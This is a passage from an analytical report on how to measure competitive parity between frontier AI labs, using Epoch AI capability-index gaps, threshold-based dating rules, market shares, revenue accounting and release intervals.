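| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, 157.91 | Anthropic, 156.31 | 1.60 | 7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, 161.29 | Anthropic, 156.31 | 4.98 | 35 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, 161.29 | Anthropic, 158.27 | 3.02 | 12 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, 161.29 | Anthropic, 161.00 | 0.29 | not counted |

The top two labs were at parity on 217 of the 306 days (71 percent) with a three-point threshold, on 9 percent of days with a one-point threshold, and on every day with a five-point threshold. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, thresholds of one, three and five points equal about 26, 78 and 130 days of progress.

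The 71 percent figure is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Two of the gaps, 2.90 and 2.95, are just inside the three-point threshold and account for 84 days. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 points would exclude both and cut the share to 43 percent. Similarly, the full count at five points depends on a gap of 4.98. Because the gap has few distinct values, a small change in the threshold either has no effect or reclassifies a month or two at once. An analyst should therefore report the gaps along with the percentage.

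The number of days at parity also depends on whether OpenAI's "Pro" models, which are enhanced versions of its main ones, are counted. Without them, OpenAI's best score from 11 December 2025 is GPT-5.2's 153.75, which is 0.32 points ahead of Google, and from 16 April 2026 Anthropic leads by 0.09 points. Excluding the Pro models raises the number of days at parity from 28 to 145 with a one-point threshold.

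The Pro models can reasonably be left out, because including them compares OpenAI's strongest versions with its rivals' ordinary ones and so exaggerates OpenAI's lead. Epoch AI's table also lists Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which are enhanced versions of xAI's and Google's models, but gives no score for either. The argument for including the Pro models is that customers could buy them and they were the best models OpenAI offered. The examples below include them, as Epoch AI's study does.

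Following one pair of labs gives another count. OpenAI and Anthropic were within one point of each other on 45 days, more days than the top two labs were. On 17 of those days, in late 2025, Google led both labs and Anthropic was 0.86 points behind OpenAI. But with a three-point threshold, they were at parity on only 94 days, because Anthropic was further behind OpenAI for most of 2025.

### Announcement and release dates

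All these counts use the release date of the version that Epoch AI scored. Using announcement dates instead could change the counts substantially. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025.

Dating o3 by its announcement would end o1's lead after three days and give o3 a lead of 172 days, the longest of any model except GPT-4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would never take the lead, because o3 outscored it. OpenAI's two lab-level spells of 194 and 216 days would join into one of 432 days.

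Parity periods also change. From 24 February to 24 March 2025, o1 was 0.91 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so OpenAI and Anthropic were level under all three thresholds above. If o3 counts from December 2024, OpenAI's lead in those weeks is 5.27 points, and the labs are not level under any of them.

For the next 22 days, until o3's release, Google led OpenAI by 2.18 points if models are dated by release, but OpenAI led Google by the same margin if they are dated by announcement. The choice of date doesn't change the size of the gap in this period, but it would reverse the answer in a study of whether labs behave differently when they are behind.

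Release dates are the better default for measuring what customers could use. They also fit the score, which belongs to the version of o3 released in April and may overstate what OpenAI had in December. But rivals knew from the announcement that a stronger model was coming, so the announcement date may be more relevant to a study of how they reacted. An analyst has to use the same type of date for every model. Dating o3 from its December announcement and its rivals from their releases would give OpenAI a head start that comes only from the method.

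Small differences in release dates can matter too. The lead-spell study ends o1's lead on 25 March 2025, when Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's table for its study of the pace of progress dates the same model to 31 March, when the preview version was released. Using that date would extend o1's lead from 98 to 104 days, and the claim that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days would be false.

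### Different data vintages

The scores also change. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. GPT-5.5 Pro leads again in the table behind the July lead-spell study. Fable 5 leads again in the table for the pace-of-progress study, which also covers models from July and August.

| Data vintage | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Ahead |
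|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 report | 161 | 160 | Anthropic, by about 1 |
| Lead-spell study | 161.00 | 161.29 | OpenAI, by 0.29 |
| Pace-of-progress study | 162.48 | 161.71 | Anthropic, by 0.77 |

OpenAI's last lead spell therefore ended on 9 June 2026 in the first and third vintages but was still running in the second. In all three, the two labs were within about a point of each other. When the gap is this small, the data are a much more reliable guide to whether the labs were close than to which was ahead.

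Larger gaps also changed. On the later scores, the nine gaps in the worked example are 3.09, 3.36, 2.77, 2.01, 1.24, 3.57, 2.62, 5.78 and 3.98. (The first gap is 3.07 from 29 September 2025, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly overtakes xAI's Grok 4 for second place.) Six of the nine grew by at least 0.7 points. The gap for 5 March 2026 changed most, widening from 2.36 to 3.57 because GPT-5.4 Pro's score rose by 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 0.57.

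The table below repeats the count of parity days with these scores.

| Scores and labs compared | Within 1 point | Within 3 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-spell study, top two labs | 28 days (9%) | 217 days (71%) | 306 days (100%) |
| Lead-spell study, without OpenAI's Pro models | 145 days (47%) | 283 days (92%) | 306 days (100%) |
| Lead-spell study, OpenAI and Anthropic only | 45 days (15%) | 94 days (31%) | 197 days (64%) |
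| Pace-of-progress study, top two labs | 0 days | 114 days (37%) | 271 days (89%) |
| Pace-of-progress study, without OpenAI's Pro models | 75 days (25%) | 180 days (59%) | 306 days (100%) |

The top two labs are within three points of each other on 37 to 92 percent of days, depending on the vintage of the index and whether Pro models count. Epoch AI says that revisions to the index are slight and rarely reorder models significantly. That fairly describes the rankings, but a revision too small to change the order can still move a gap across a threshold.

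Revisions continued in the autumn. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and by 23 October Epoch AI had it at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scores are rounded, so the true change was between one and three points.

Economists use the term "real-time data" for the figures that were available at the time. To build a real-time series for the ECI, an analyst needs saved copies of the index, because the current table overwrites the old scores.

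### A rule for dating parity periods

Counting the days at parity is enough to measure how common parity was. Comparing behaviour in close and less close periods also requires start and end dates, and a single threshold makes these dates unreliable when the gap hovers around it. With a threshold of 3, for example, a gap that goes from 2.9 to 3.1 and back to 2.9 would end one period and start another, although nothing important has changed.

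Using a lower threshold for entry than for exit avoids this. A thermostat works the same way, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20. The following rule applies the idea to labs.

1. Before looking at the gaps, choose the labs to compare, the model versions that count, the type of date and the data vintage.
2. For each day, subtract the second lab's best score from the leader's, and note which lab is ahead.
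3. Start a parity period on the first day the gap is at or below the entry threshold.
4. Continue the period until the gap rises above the exit threshold, and end it on the day before.
5. Discard any finished period shorter than the minimum duration.
6. If the gap is between the two thresholds on the first day of the data, look at earlier data to find out whether a period was already under way. If there are none, mark the starting state as unknown.
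7. If a period is still running on the last day of the data, record its length so far as a minimum and leave its end date blank.
8. Repeat the procedure with another data vintage and slightly different thresholds, and report which dates move.

The thresholds need to be justified independently of the dates they produce. One source is Armstrong and colleagues' model, which gives a two-month threshold for labs at maximum enmity if full precautions would delay a release by two months. At 14 points a year, two months of progress is 2.33 points, which can serve as the entry threshold.

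An exit threshold of three months, or 3.5 points, leaves a margin of 1.17 points. That is about the size of the largest revision between the two vintages, so most revisions will be too small to end a period and immediately start another. A minimum duration of 49 days is reasonable because it is the median lead of a single model. With a shorter minimum, the interval between one leading release and the next would often count as a period of its own.

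The worked example starts on 7 August 2025, when the gap was 2.90 points, between the two thresholds, so step 6 matters. In the lead-spell study's table, the gap had been 2.2 points or less since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release on 24 February 2025, so a parity period had already begun. It continued through the autumn, when the gap reached 3.38 but never exceeded 3.5, and ended when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. An analyst who ignored the earlier data would have started the period on 11 December 2025, 290 days too late.

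The table compares this rule with two single-threshold versions. All of them use the 49-day minimum for finished periods.

| Rule | Lead-spell study's scores | Pace-of-progress study's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and exit at 2.33 points | 24 Feb to 6 Aug 2025; 11 Dec 2025 to 4 Mar 2026; from 9 June 2026 | 24 Feb to 15 Apr 2025; 5 June to 6 Aug 2025; 11 Dec 2025 to 4 Mar 2026; from 9 June 2026 |
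| Enter and exit at 3.5 points | 20 Jan 2025 to 22 Apr 2026; from 28 May 2026 | 20 Jan 2025 to 4 Mar 2026; from 9 June 2026 |
| Enter at 2.33, exit above 3.5 | 24 Feb 2025 to 22 Apr 2026; from 9 June 2026 | 24 Feb 2025 to 4 Mar 2026; from 9 June 2026 |

The strict single threshold splits 2025 into different periods depending on the vintage. One split occurs because the gap after o3's release was 2.18 points in one vintage and 2.43 in the other. With two thresholds, both vintages give the same start dates, but their end dates for the first period still differ by 49 days because the March 2026 gap of 3.57 points is just above the exit threshold.

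That disagreement also depends on the estimated pace of progress. With Epoch AI's other estimate of 15.5 points a year, three months of progress is 3.9 points, and both vintages end the first period on 22 April 2026. A careful analyst would report that the end date is uncertain and check whether any conclusion about the labs' behaviour depends on releases made between 5 March and 22 April.

The drawback of using two thresholds is that the long period includes 126 days in late 2025 when the gap was between 2.9 and 3.4 points, wider than in the two months that justified the entry threshold. If labs respond to each day's gap, including these days will dilute the comparison. If they respond to a general sense of how close the race is, which changes more slowly, the longer period is the better description.

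The period that began on 9 June 2026 shows why unfinished periods need separate treatment. The last release in the lead-spell study's table is from 16 June, when the period was a week old and could still have ended before reaching the 49 days needed to qualify. In the later table, no release up to 2 August changed the gap of 0.77 points. By then the period had lasted 54 days, counting the time when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, so it qualified even though its end was unknown.

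Dropping unfinished periods from an average would make periods of parity look shorter than they are, because a long period is more likely than a short one to be running when the data stop. Treating the last day of data as the end of an unfinished period has the same effect. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include an unfinished period as "at least 54 days". With only two periods, though, it's better to list them.

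A period can also end soon after an analyst stops collecting data. On 23 October 2026, Epoch AI ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first. On 11 November, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is eight points above the 166 that Lee had given GPT-6 Astra, although the two scores come from different vintages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was also in the top two that month, so the break in parity may have been short. Dating the break would require each model's exact release date and scores from one vintage.

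The rule also treats each model's best-estimate score as exact, but the 90 percent intervals in the later table run from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The newer statistical method that Barry describes could instead give a probability that two labs were within a threshold of each other on a given day. An analyst could then run the rule on many plausible sets of scores and report how often each day falls within a parity period.

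### Other ways of dating periods

Researchers who study other technologies also date episodes with thresholds. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components to find out whether the best products improve steadily or in bursts. They took the 99th percentile of each year's products as the frontier and counted an advance when the frontier improved at least 1.26-fold over its previous best. An episode is an unbroken run of years with an advance, and a missing year ends it. In their detailed sample of 29 capabilities, 77.8 percent of episodes lasted a single year.

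Their method has two features that are useful for dating parity. They vary the threshold to see whether the result depends on it, and they use a percentile so that one unusual product can't set the frontier. A percentile won't work for comparing AI labs, because each lab has only one or two leading models at a time. That comparison has to rely on repeated testing and margins of error instead.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also exclude incomplete data from one of their measures, the share of a three-year gain that comes in the first year. This is right for that measure because the share can't be calculated until all three years are over. But excluding incomplete data when measuring the length of parity periods would remove the unfinished periods and create the bias described above.

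Economists face a similar problem when they date recessions. A standard procedure, which Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published in 1971, finds the peaks and troughs of a monthly series such as industrial production. After smoothing the series, it identifies months that are higher or lower than the five months on either side. Peaks and troughs must alternate, each upswing or downswing must last at least five months, and a full cycle must last at least fifteen. The procedure also excludes turning points within six months of either end of the data.

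Applied to the gap between labs, this method would find when the gap was narrowing or widening, not when it was small. For example, between 17 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, OpenAI's lead over the second lab fell from 7.6 to 3.0 points, but by the rule above the labs were not yet level. Narrowing phases would suit a study of whether labs become less careful when a rival is catching up, whatever the size of the lead.

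The standard settings are also too long for AI. In the worked example, the gap narrowed for four months, from 7 October 2025 to 5 February 2026, and then mostly widened for eleven weeks, until 23 April. The five-month minimum would reject both phases. The example covers only ten months, so ignoring six months at each end would exclude all of it.

An analyst could shorten these limits, but should then be careful about applying a minimum to breaks as well as to parity periods. In the lead-spell study's table, the break in spring 2026 lasted 47 days. A 49-day minimum for breaks would remove it and leave one parity period running from February 2025 to the end of the data. On the later scores, the break lasted 96 days and would remain.

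Structural-break tests look for dates at which the average of a series changed by more than chance would explain. They can find a change without a parity threshold, but deciding whether the labs were level afterwards still requires one. A fall in the average gap from 12 points to 8 could be a clear break without producing parity.

The larger problem is the small number of releases. The worked example has 306 daily gaps but only nine different values, each repeated until the next relevant release. A test that treated the days as independent observations would find strong evidence of a break at almost every release, because the gap doesn't vary between releases.

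Using one observation per release avoids that mistake but leaves very little data. If each side of the break must contain at least two observations, the best single break in the nine gaps is at 23 April 2026, where the average rises from 2.1 to 4.0 points. The F statistic, which compares the size of the shift with the remaining variation, is 4.3. The threshold for significance at the 5 percent level is 5.6 if the analyst chose the date in advance, and higher if the date was found by searching. So the test can't distinguish the largest change in the series from chance, although OpenAI's lead over Anthropic more than tripled that day.

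More data would help, but perhaps not enough to date periods that last only months. When Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress across several years of models, its 90 percent interval for the date of the change was 17 months wide.

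## Market share as a measure of closeness

Market shares compare labs' sales, unlike benchmarks and votes, which compare their models. Sales may matter more to a company deciding whether to delay a launch for another month of testing. But sales also depend on price, habit and marketing, so two labs with equally good models can have very unequal shares.

### Ratio, effective number and turnover

The simplest measure of closeness is the ratio of the two largest market shares. If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the ratio is 50/30, or about 1.67. A ratio of 1 means the two leaders have equal shares.

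The effective number of developers takes every company's market share into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index. If three companies hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and the effective number is about 2.6. The market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 companies of equal size.

Turnover is the amount of market share that moves between companies over a period. It is calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in each company's share, because the sum counts each point twice, once for the company that lost it and once for the company that gained it. The table shows three possible outcomes for the same companies a year later.

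| Shares a year later | Ratio of top two | Effective number | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 1.67 | 2.6 | 0 points |
| 40, 40, 20 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 10 points |
| 30, 50, 20 | 1.67 | 2.6 | 20 points |

In the last row the first two companies have swapped places, but the ratio and the effective number are unchanged.

The ratio is the nearest equivalent to the gap between the top two labs. The effective number of companies can rank markets in the opposite order, because it also depends on the smaller companies. A market split 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent has 3.6 effective companies. One split 40, 40, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent has only 3.0, even though its top two companies are level.

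### Different markets, different gaps

Ramp, a company through which US businesses pay for software and other expenses, tracks how many of its customers pay each lab. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) published Ramp's October figures. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which software calls a model. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the total revenue in Anthropic's stock market filing, and *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gave a total revenue figure for OpenAI.

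| Market | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic/OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses paying the lab, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | 1.10 |
| Business spending on APIs, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1.77 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | – | 1.70 |

OpenAI is ahead among consumers. Pejic, who writes for technology investors, says ChatGPT is still dominant there but its lead is shrinking dramatically, though this is a judgement in an opinion article rather than a count of users. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) says most of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every day pay nothing, so user numbers are also a poor guide to revenue.

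Ramp reports the percentage of businesses that pay each lab. Because a business can pay more than one, these percentages are not market shares, although Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes the May figures, 41 percent for Anthropic and 39 percent for OpenAI, as market shares. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI. That month's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those that bought AI, paid both labs. An effective number calculated from these percentages would be meaningless.

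The index also gives every customer equal weight. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that it covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month. Kharazian reports that one percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The two labs could therefore be level on Ramp's index but far apart in revenue if the largest customers preferred one of them. Ramp has an interest in promoting its data but no obvious stake in which lab is ahead.

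Menlo Ventures has an interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic, as 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) notes. Its market-share estimates draw on a survey that the polling company Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). The nearly 400 US decision-makers who responded control just over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2 percent of the $177 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates for businesses worldwide. Anthropic's higher revenue supports the order of the two labs, but the exact shares are less certain.

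If the estimates are roughly right, this market has become less close. A year earlier, Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Since then, the ratio of the top two shares has risen from 1.48 to 1.77, the effective number of developers has fallen from about 3.5 to 2.4, and 19 percentage points of share have moved between developers. Over the same period, the two leaders drew closer on the ECI. OpenAI led Anthropic by 5.7 points in August 2025 and by two points in Lee's autumn 2026 comparison.

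Market share also reverses the ECI's ranking, since Anthropic sold more through APIs than OpenAI in 2025 but trailed it on the ECI all year. Coding probably explains much of this difference. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and Lee found Anthropic ahead in software engineering. Unlike the ECI, a spending share weights each ability by what customers pay for it.

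Google's 9 percent probably understates its position. Pejic points out that Google sells much of its business AI within Google Workspace and Google Cloud, where it does not appear as separate API spending.

Developer traffic can be measured in tokens or in dollars, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Menlo Ventures found that open-weight models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, so 19 percent of the tokens brings in about 4 percent of the money. An analyst asking whether open models are catching up commercially could cite either trend.

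OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that total weekly traffic on its marketplace, which Raman and colleagues used to measure usage, grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. By November, software agents sent 79 percent of the tokens. A few large coding tools can now shift labs' shares of this traffic more by changing their default models than many individual users can.

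### How quickly a model loses its share

The most detailed study of market shares is *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, version dated 2 December), which examines how fast a model loses commercial value when better ones appear. The three economists reconstructed weekly usage on OpenRouter from 437 saved copies of its web pages and from OpenRouter's official data, and took prices and test results from Artificial Analysis. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price.

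A version's weights stay the same after release, so a fall in its share should reflect changes in the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tracked 62 frontier versions from their fourth week of sales, counting a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth of available models by capability when it appeared. The median version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its initial share left.

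This loss of share does not necessarily mean a loss of income. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8 percent less than at the start.

To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a reference group. They assumed that the appeal of these versions was constant, so their shares fell only because the alternatives improved. They used the size of that fall to calculate the total appeal of the alternatives, then divided it among the products that gained share.

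For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from rivals accounted for 84 percent of the lost market share, and the developer's own newer versions accounted for 14 percent. The 95 percent interval for the rivals' figure is 63 to 112 percent (it can exceed 100 because other factors can offset part of the loss). Using versions at least a year old as the reference group lowers the rivals' figure to 53 percent, but no such versions exist for the first year of the data.

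The timing of releases provides weaker evidence. An older version's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 21 percent in the 310 four-week windows without one. Zhang and colleagues respond that such quiet windows are rare and mostly involve models far from the frontier, so they make a poor comparison group. That is reasonable, but it means the case that rivals caused the decline depends on the accounting and its assumption of constant appeal.

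Versions can also turn over quickly while the same lab stays in the lead. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share of between a third and two thirds. It kept replacing its own models, much as OpenAI did during its long lead on the ECI. The Herfindahl index for developers' revenue averaged 0.35 in the last quarter of the archived data, which ends in May 2026. That is equivalent to about 2.9 developers with equal shares.

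OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of code. Its data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the labs' own apps. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results apply to "contestable revenue", the part of the market that rivals can most easily win.

### Why a small lead can be worth a lot

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to capability. In their model, if two products have the same price and other features, the ratio of their shares is:

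e^(2.74 × capability gap)

The gap between developers is measured in standard deviations of capability across the models on sale. In the worked example, three equal developers each have 27 percent of the market, and the remaining 19 percent goes to free, open and unmatched models. If one developer moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its appeal rises by a factor of e^0.82, or 2.28. Its weight in the market then rises from 0.27 to 0.61 and the total from 1 to 1.34, so its share is 0.61/1.34, or 46 percent. Each rival's share falls to 20 percent. If the developer instead falls 0.3 standard deviations behind, its share drops to 14 percent.

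The best available model improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a lead of 0.3 standard deviations equals about three and a half months of progress. The same formula gives the market shares for smaller leads.

| Lead over both rivals | Leader's share | Each rival's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 32% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 37% | 23% | 1.6 |
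| 3 months | 43% | 21% | 2.0 |
| 3.5 months | 46% | 20% | 2.3 |

Shares respond this strongly because a buyer picks the model that seems best for a job and may send it every request, rather than dividing its spending in proportion to quality. When many buyers are nearly indifferent between models, a small improvement in one can win most of them at once.

The formula has the same form as Arena's but is much steeper. On Arena, a ratio of 2.3 would require a gap of about 143 points, nearly ten times the gap between the top two labs in November. One likely reason is that small differences add up over long tasks. Suppose one model fails at 1 percent of steps and another at 2 percent, and any failure ruins the task. The first would complete a 50-step task 61 percent of the time and the second 36 percent. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found that buyers were about six times as sensitive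 to capability in programming as in trivia.

In the worked case, a lab that is level with its rivals gains 19 points of share by moving ahead and loses 13 by falling behind. Zhang and colleagues use this imbalance in a separate model of release timing.

The 46 percent is a prediction from the fitted model, not an observed result. Several checks support the model. Measuring capability with the ECI changed the estimated sensitivity by only 11 percent, and the model predicted on average how fast shares would decline across twelve types of use. In one check that did not support it, the share that existing models lost in the eight weeks after a rival release was unrelated to how capable the new model was. The researchers attribute this to overlapping releases, since each eight-week window contains three on average.

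Higher sales do not always indicate greater capability. The largest share in the data is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 83 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in February 2025, when Anthropic was at least 7.6 points behind OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o1 sold much less than their scores and prices would predict, probably because they use more tokens for the same task.

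The demand model suggests a threshold for parity. The dating rule in the previous section treated two labs as level when less than two months of progress separated them. In the model, a two-month lead corresponds to a share ratio of 1.6, so an analyst who accepts that rule should also treat ratios up to 1.6 as consistent with parity. The more obvious thresholds of 1.1 or 1.2 would require the labs to be within a month of each other. In September 2026, the ratio between Anthropic and OpenAI in API spending was 1.77, so they were not level even by the 1.6 threshold.

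### OpenAI's $50 billion or $70 billion

Revenue depends heavily on accounting, even though it looks more reliable than a survey. In September 2026, for example, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue, or run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year), was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put the figure at $50 billion.

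The business hadn't shrunk. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) found this method in the company's stock market filing. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, so if the provider kept $20 of a $100 sale, OpenAI would report $80. According to Mills, the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison.

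The gap between the companies depends on which figure an analyst uses and on the date of Anthropic's figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, and Parekh put it at $81 billion in late November.

| Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI at $50 billion | OpenAI at $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion (July) | Anthropic ahead, ratio 1.30 | OpenAI ahead, ratio 1.08 |
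| $81 billion (November) | Anthropic ahead, ratio 1.62 | Anthropic ahead, ratio 1.16 |

Which company is ahead depends on the accounting method if the July figure is used, and so does whether they are level under a threshold of 1.6 if the November figure is used. The $70 billion figure matches Anthropic's method better, but it came from information shared with investors while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes from a formal filing. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an account of a Bloomberg report, says that investors who tried to convert one company's figures to the other's method concluded they lacked the information to do so accurately.

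Parekh's comparison can also mislead because it sets Anthropic's current sales of $81 billion against a forecast for OpenAI, a figure "headed to about $70 billion". OpenAI reportedly expected its run rate to approach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year.

Run rates also overstate what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, although its run rate was above $9 billion at the end of that year. Both figures can be accurate, because a company whose run rate grows smoothly from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year, as Anthropic's roughly did, takes in only about $3.6 billion during that year.

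The accounting method can also change the date when two companies draw level. You and Bye put the companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate had reached just over $40 billion by August. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter. If growth was otherwise steady, their run rates crossed at around $27 billion near the end of March. Raising OpenAI's figures by 40 percent, the same proportion as an increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, moves the crossing to about mid-June. OpenAI led by 2.4 points on the ECI at the end of March, but by mid-June the labs were within a point of each other. The accounting method therefore determines whether the labs drew level in revenue before or after they did in capability.

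By late November, their best public models were tied at about 174 on the ECI, according to Parekh. Anthropic's run rate was still $11 billion or $31 billion higher, depending on the method.

### Delay and switching costs

Market shares lag behind capability because buyers take time to switch models. A company has to test a new model on its own work and adapt its software before it can benefit. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 12 percent of the remaining adjustment takes place each week on OpenRouter, so half of the full adjustment takes about five and a half weeks.

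Market share lags capability, so using it to date periods of parity can place their start too late. Suppose Birch, an invented lab, has been 0.3 standard deviations behind another, Alder, in capability for long enough that Alder has 46 percent of the market and Birch 20 percent. If Birch then draws level in capability, the ratio of Alder's share to Birch's starts at 2.3 and doesn't fall below 1.6 until the fifth week.

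Now suppose that Birch instead jumps 0.3 standard deviations ahead. Its share rises as Alder's falls, and the two are equal after five and a half weeks. The ratio of their shares stays within 1.6 from the second week to the twelfth, although Birch is three and a half months ahead the whole time. An analyst who looked only at shares would record this change of leader as a ten-week parity period.

These calculations apply a rate estimated for individual versions to whole labs, in a market where switching is unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses with negotiated contracts to move more slowly. The labs' own consumer apps usually switch to the newest model on release day, so old versions disappear quickly without any users moving to a rival.

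Labs with similarly capable models can have unequal market shares for reasons other than slow adoption. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI in October, a month after Menlo Ventures' survey put Google's share of API spending at 9 percent and Anthropic's at 55 percent. Some of that gap may close as buyers respond to newer Google models, but API spending would never include sales through Google's other products.

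Switching costs are not high for every customer. Half of the businesses on Ramp that buy AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SpaceXAI's share of Ramp customers rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October. Even on OpenRouter, though, shares rarely have time to settle before a new model takes the lead. The median model keeps first place on the ECI for seven weeks, and about 40 percent of the adjustment in shares remains after that time.

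## Release dates and unreleased models

Release dates are easy to collect because companies publish them, and nobody has to run a benchmark or gather votes. But "days between releases" can refer to several intervals, and most of them are weak evidence of how close two labs are.

### Three kinds of interval

The industry interval is the time between one release and the next, whichever labs they come from. The release gap is the time from one lab's release to a particular rival's next release. The response time is the time from a capability's first appearance to a rival's first model that is at least as good. Only the response time measures catching up, because the industry interval and the release gap don't depend on how good the models are.

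The invented labs Alder and Birch made four releases in 181 days, so their industry interval averaged 60 days. Their release gaps were similar, at 59 to 61 days, because the labs took turns. But Birch's first model fell four points short of Alder 1. Its second model matched both Alder 1 and Alder 2, 181 days after the release of the first and 61 days after the release of the second.

The industry interval shrinks when more companies start releasing models. If five labs each release a model every 50 days on evenly staggered dates, a new model appears every ten days. If five more labs join at the same rate, one appears every five days, even if the new labs' models are years behind.

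The gap between two labs' releases can be short by chance. Suppose a lab releases a model every 35 days and ignores its rival. Its next release will still follow a rival's launch by about 18 days on average. To show that labs react to each other, a researcher has to find an average gap shorter than that.

### What counts as a release

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The average interval between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would appear every day by about 2029. But Segreto attributes much of the fall to the growing number of labs. Individual labs are far slower, with Anthropic releasing a model every 29 days on average in 2026 and OpenAI every 35.

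SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses a narrower definition of a release and gets intervals about twice as long for the same two companies. In the year to June 2026, it shows six releases by Anthropic, or one every 61 days on average, and five by OpenAI, or one every 73 days. It leaves out point releases but counts GPT-5.5, so even this definition involves judgement.

Other definitions use capability instead of names. Zhang and colleagues found that a version in the top tenth of available models appeared on OpenRouter eleven times a year. A stricter definition counts only models that took first place on the ECI.

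| Tally | What counts | One release every |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto, 2026 to mid-July | Flagship models from seven labs, including smaller updates | 8 days |
| SwiftAlerts, year to June 2026 | Major versions from five labs | 21 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 to 2026 | Versions in the top tenth by capability | 33 days |
| Epoch AI's lead-spell scores, 1 January to 8 June 2026 | Models that took first place on the ECI | 53 days |

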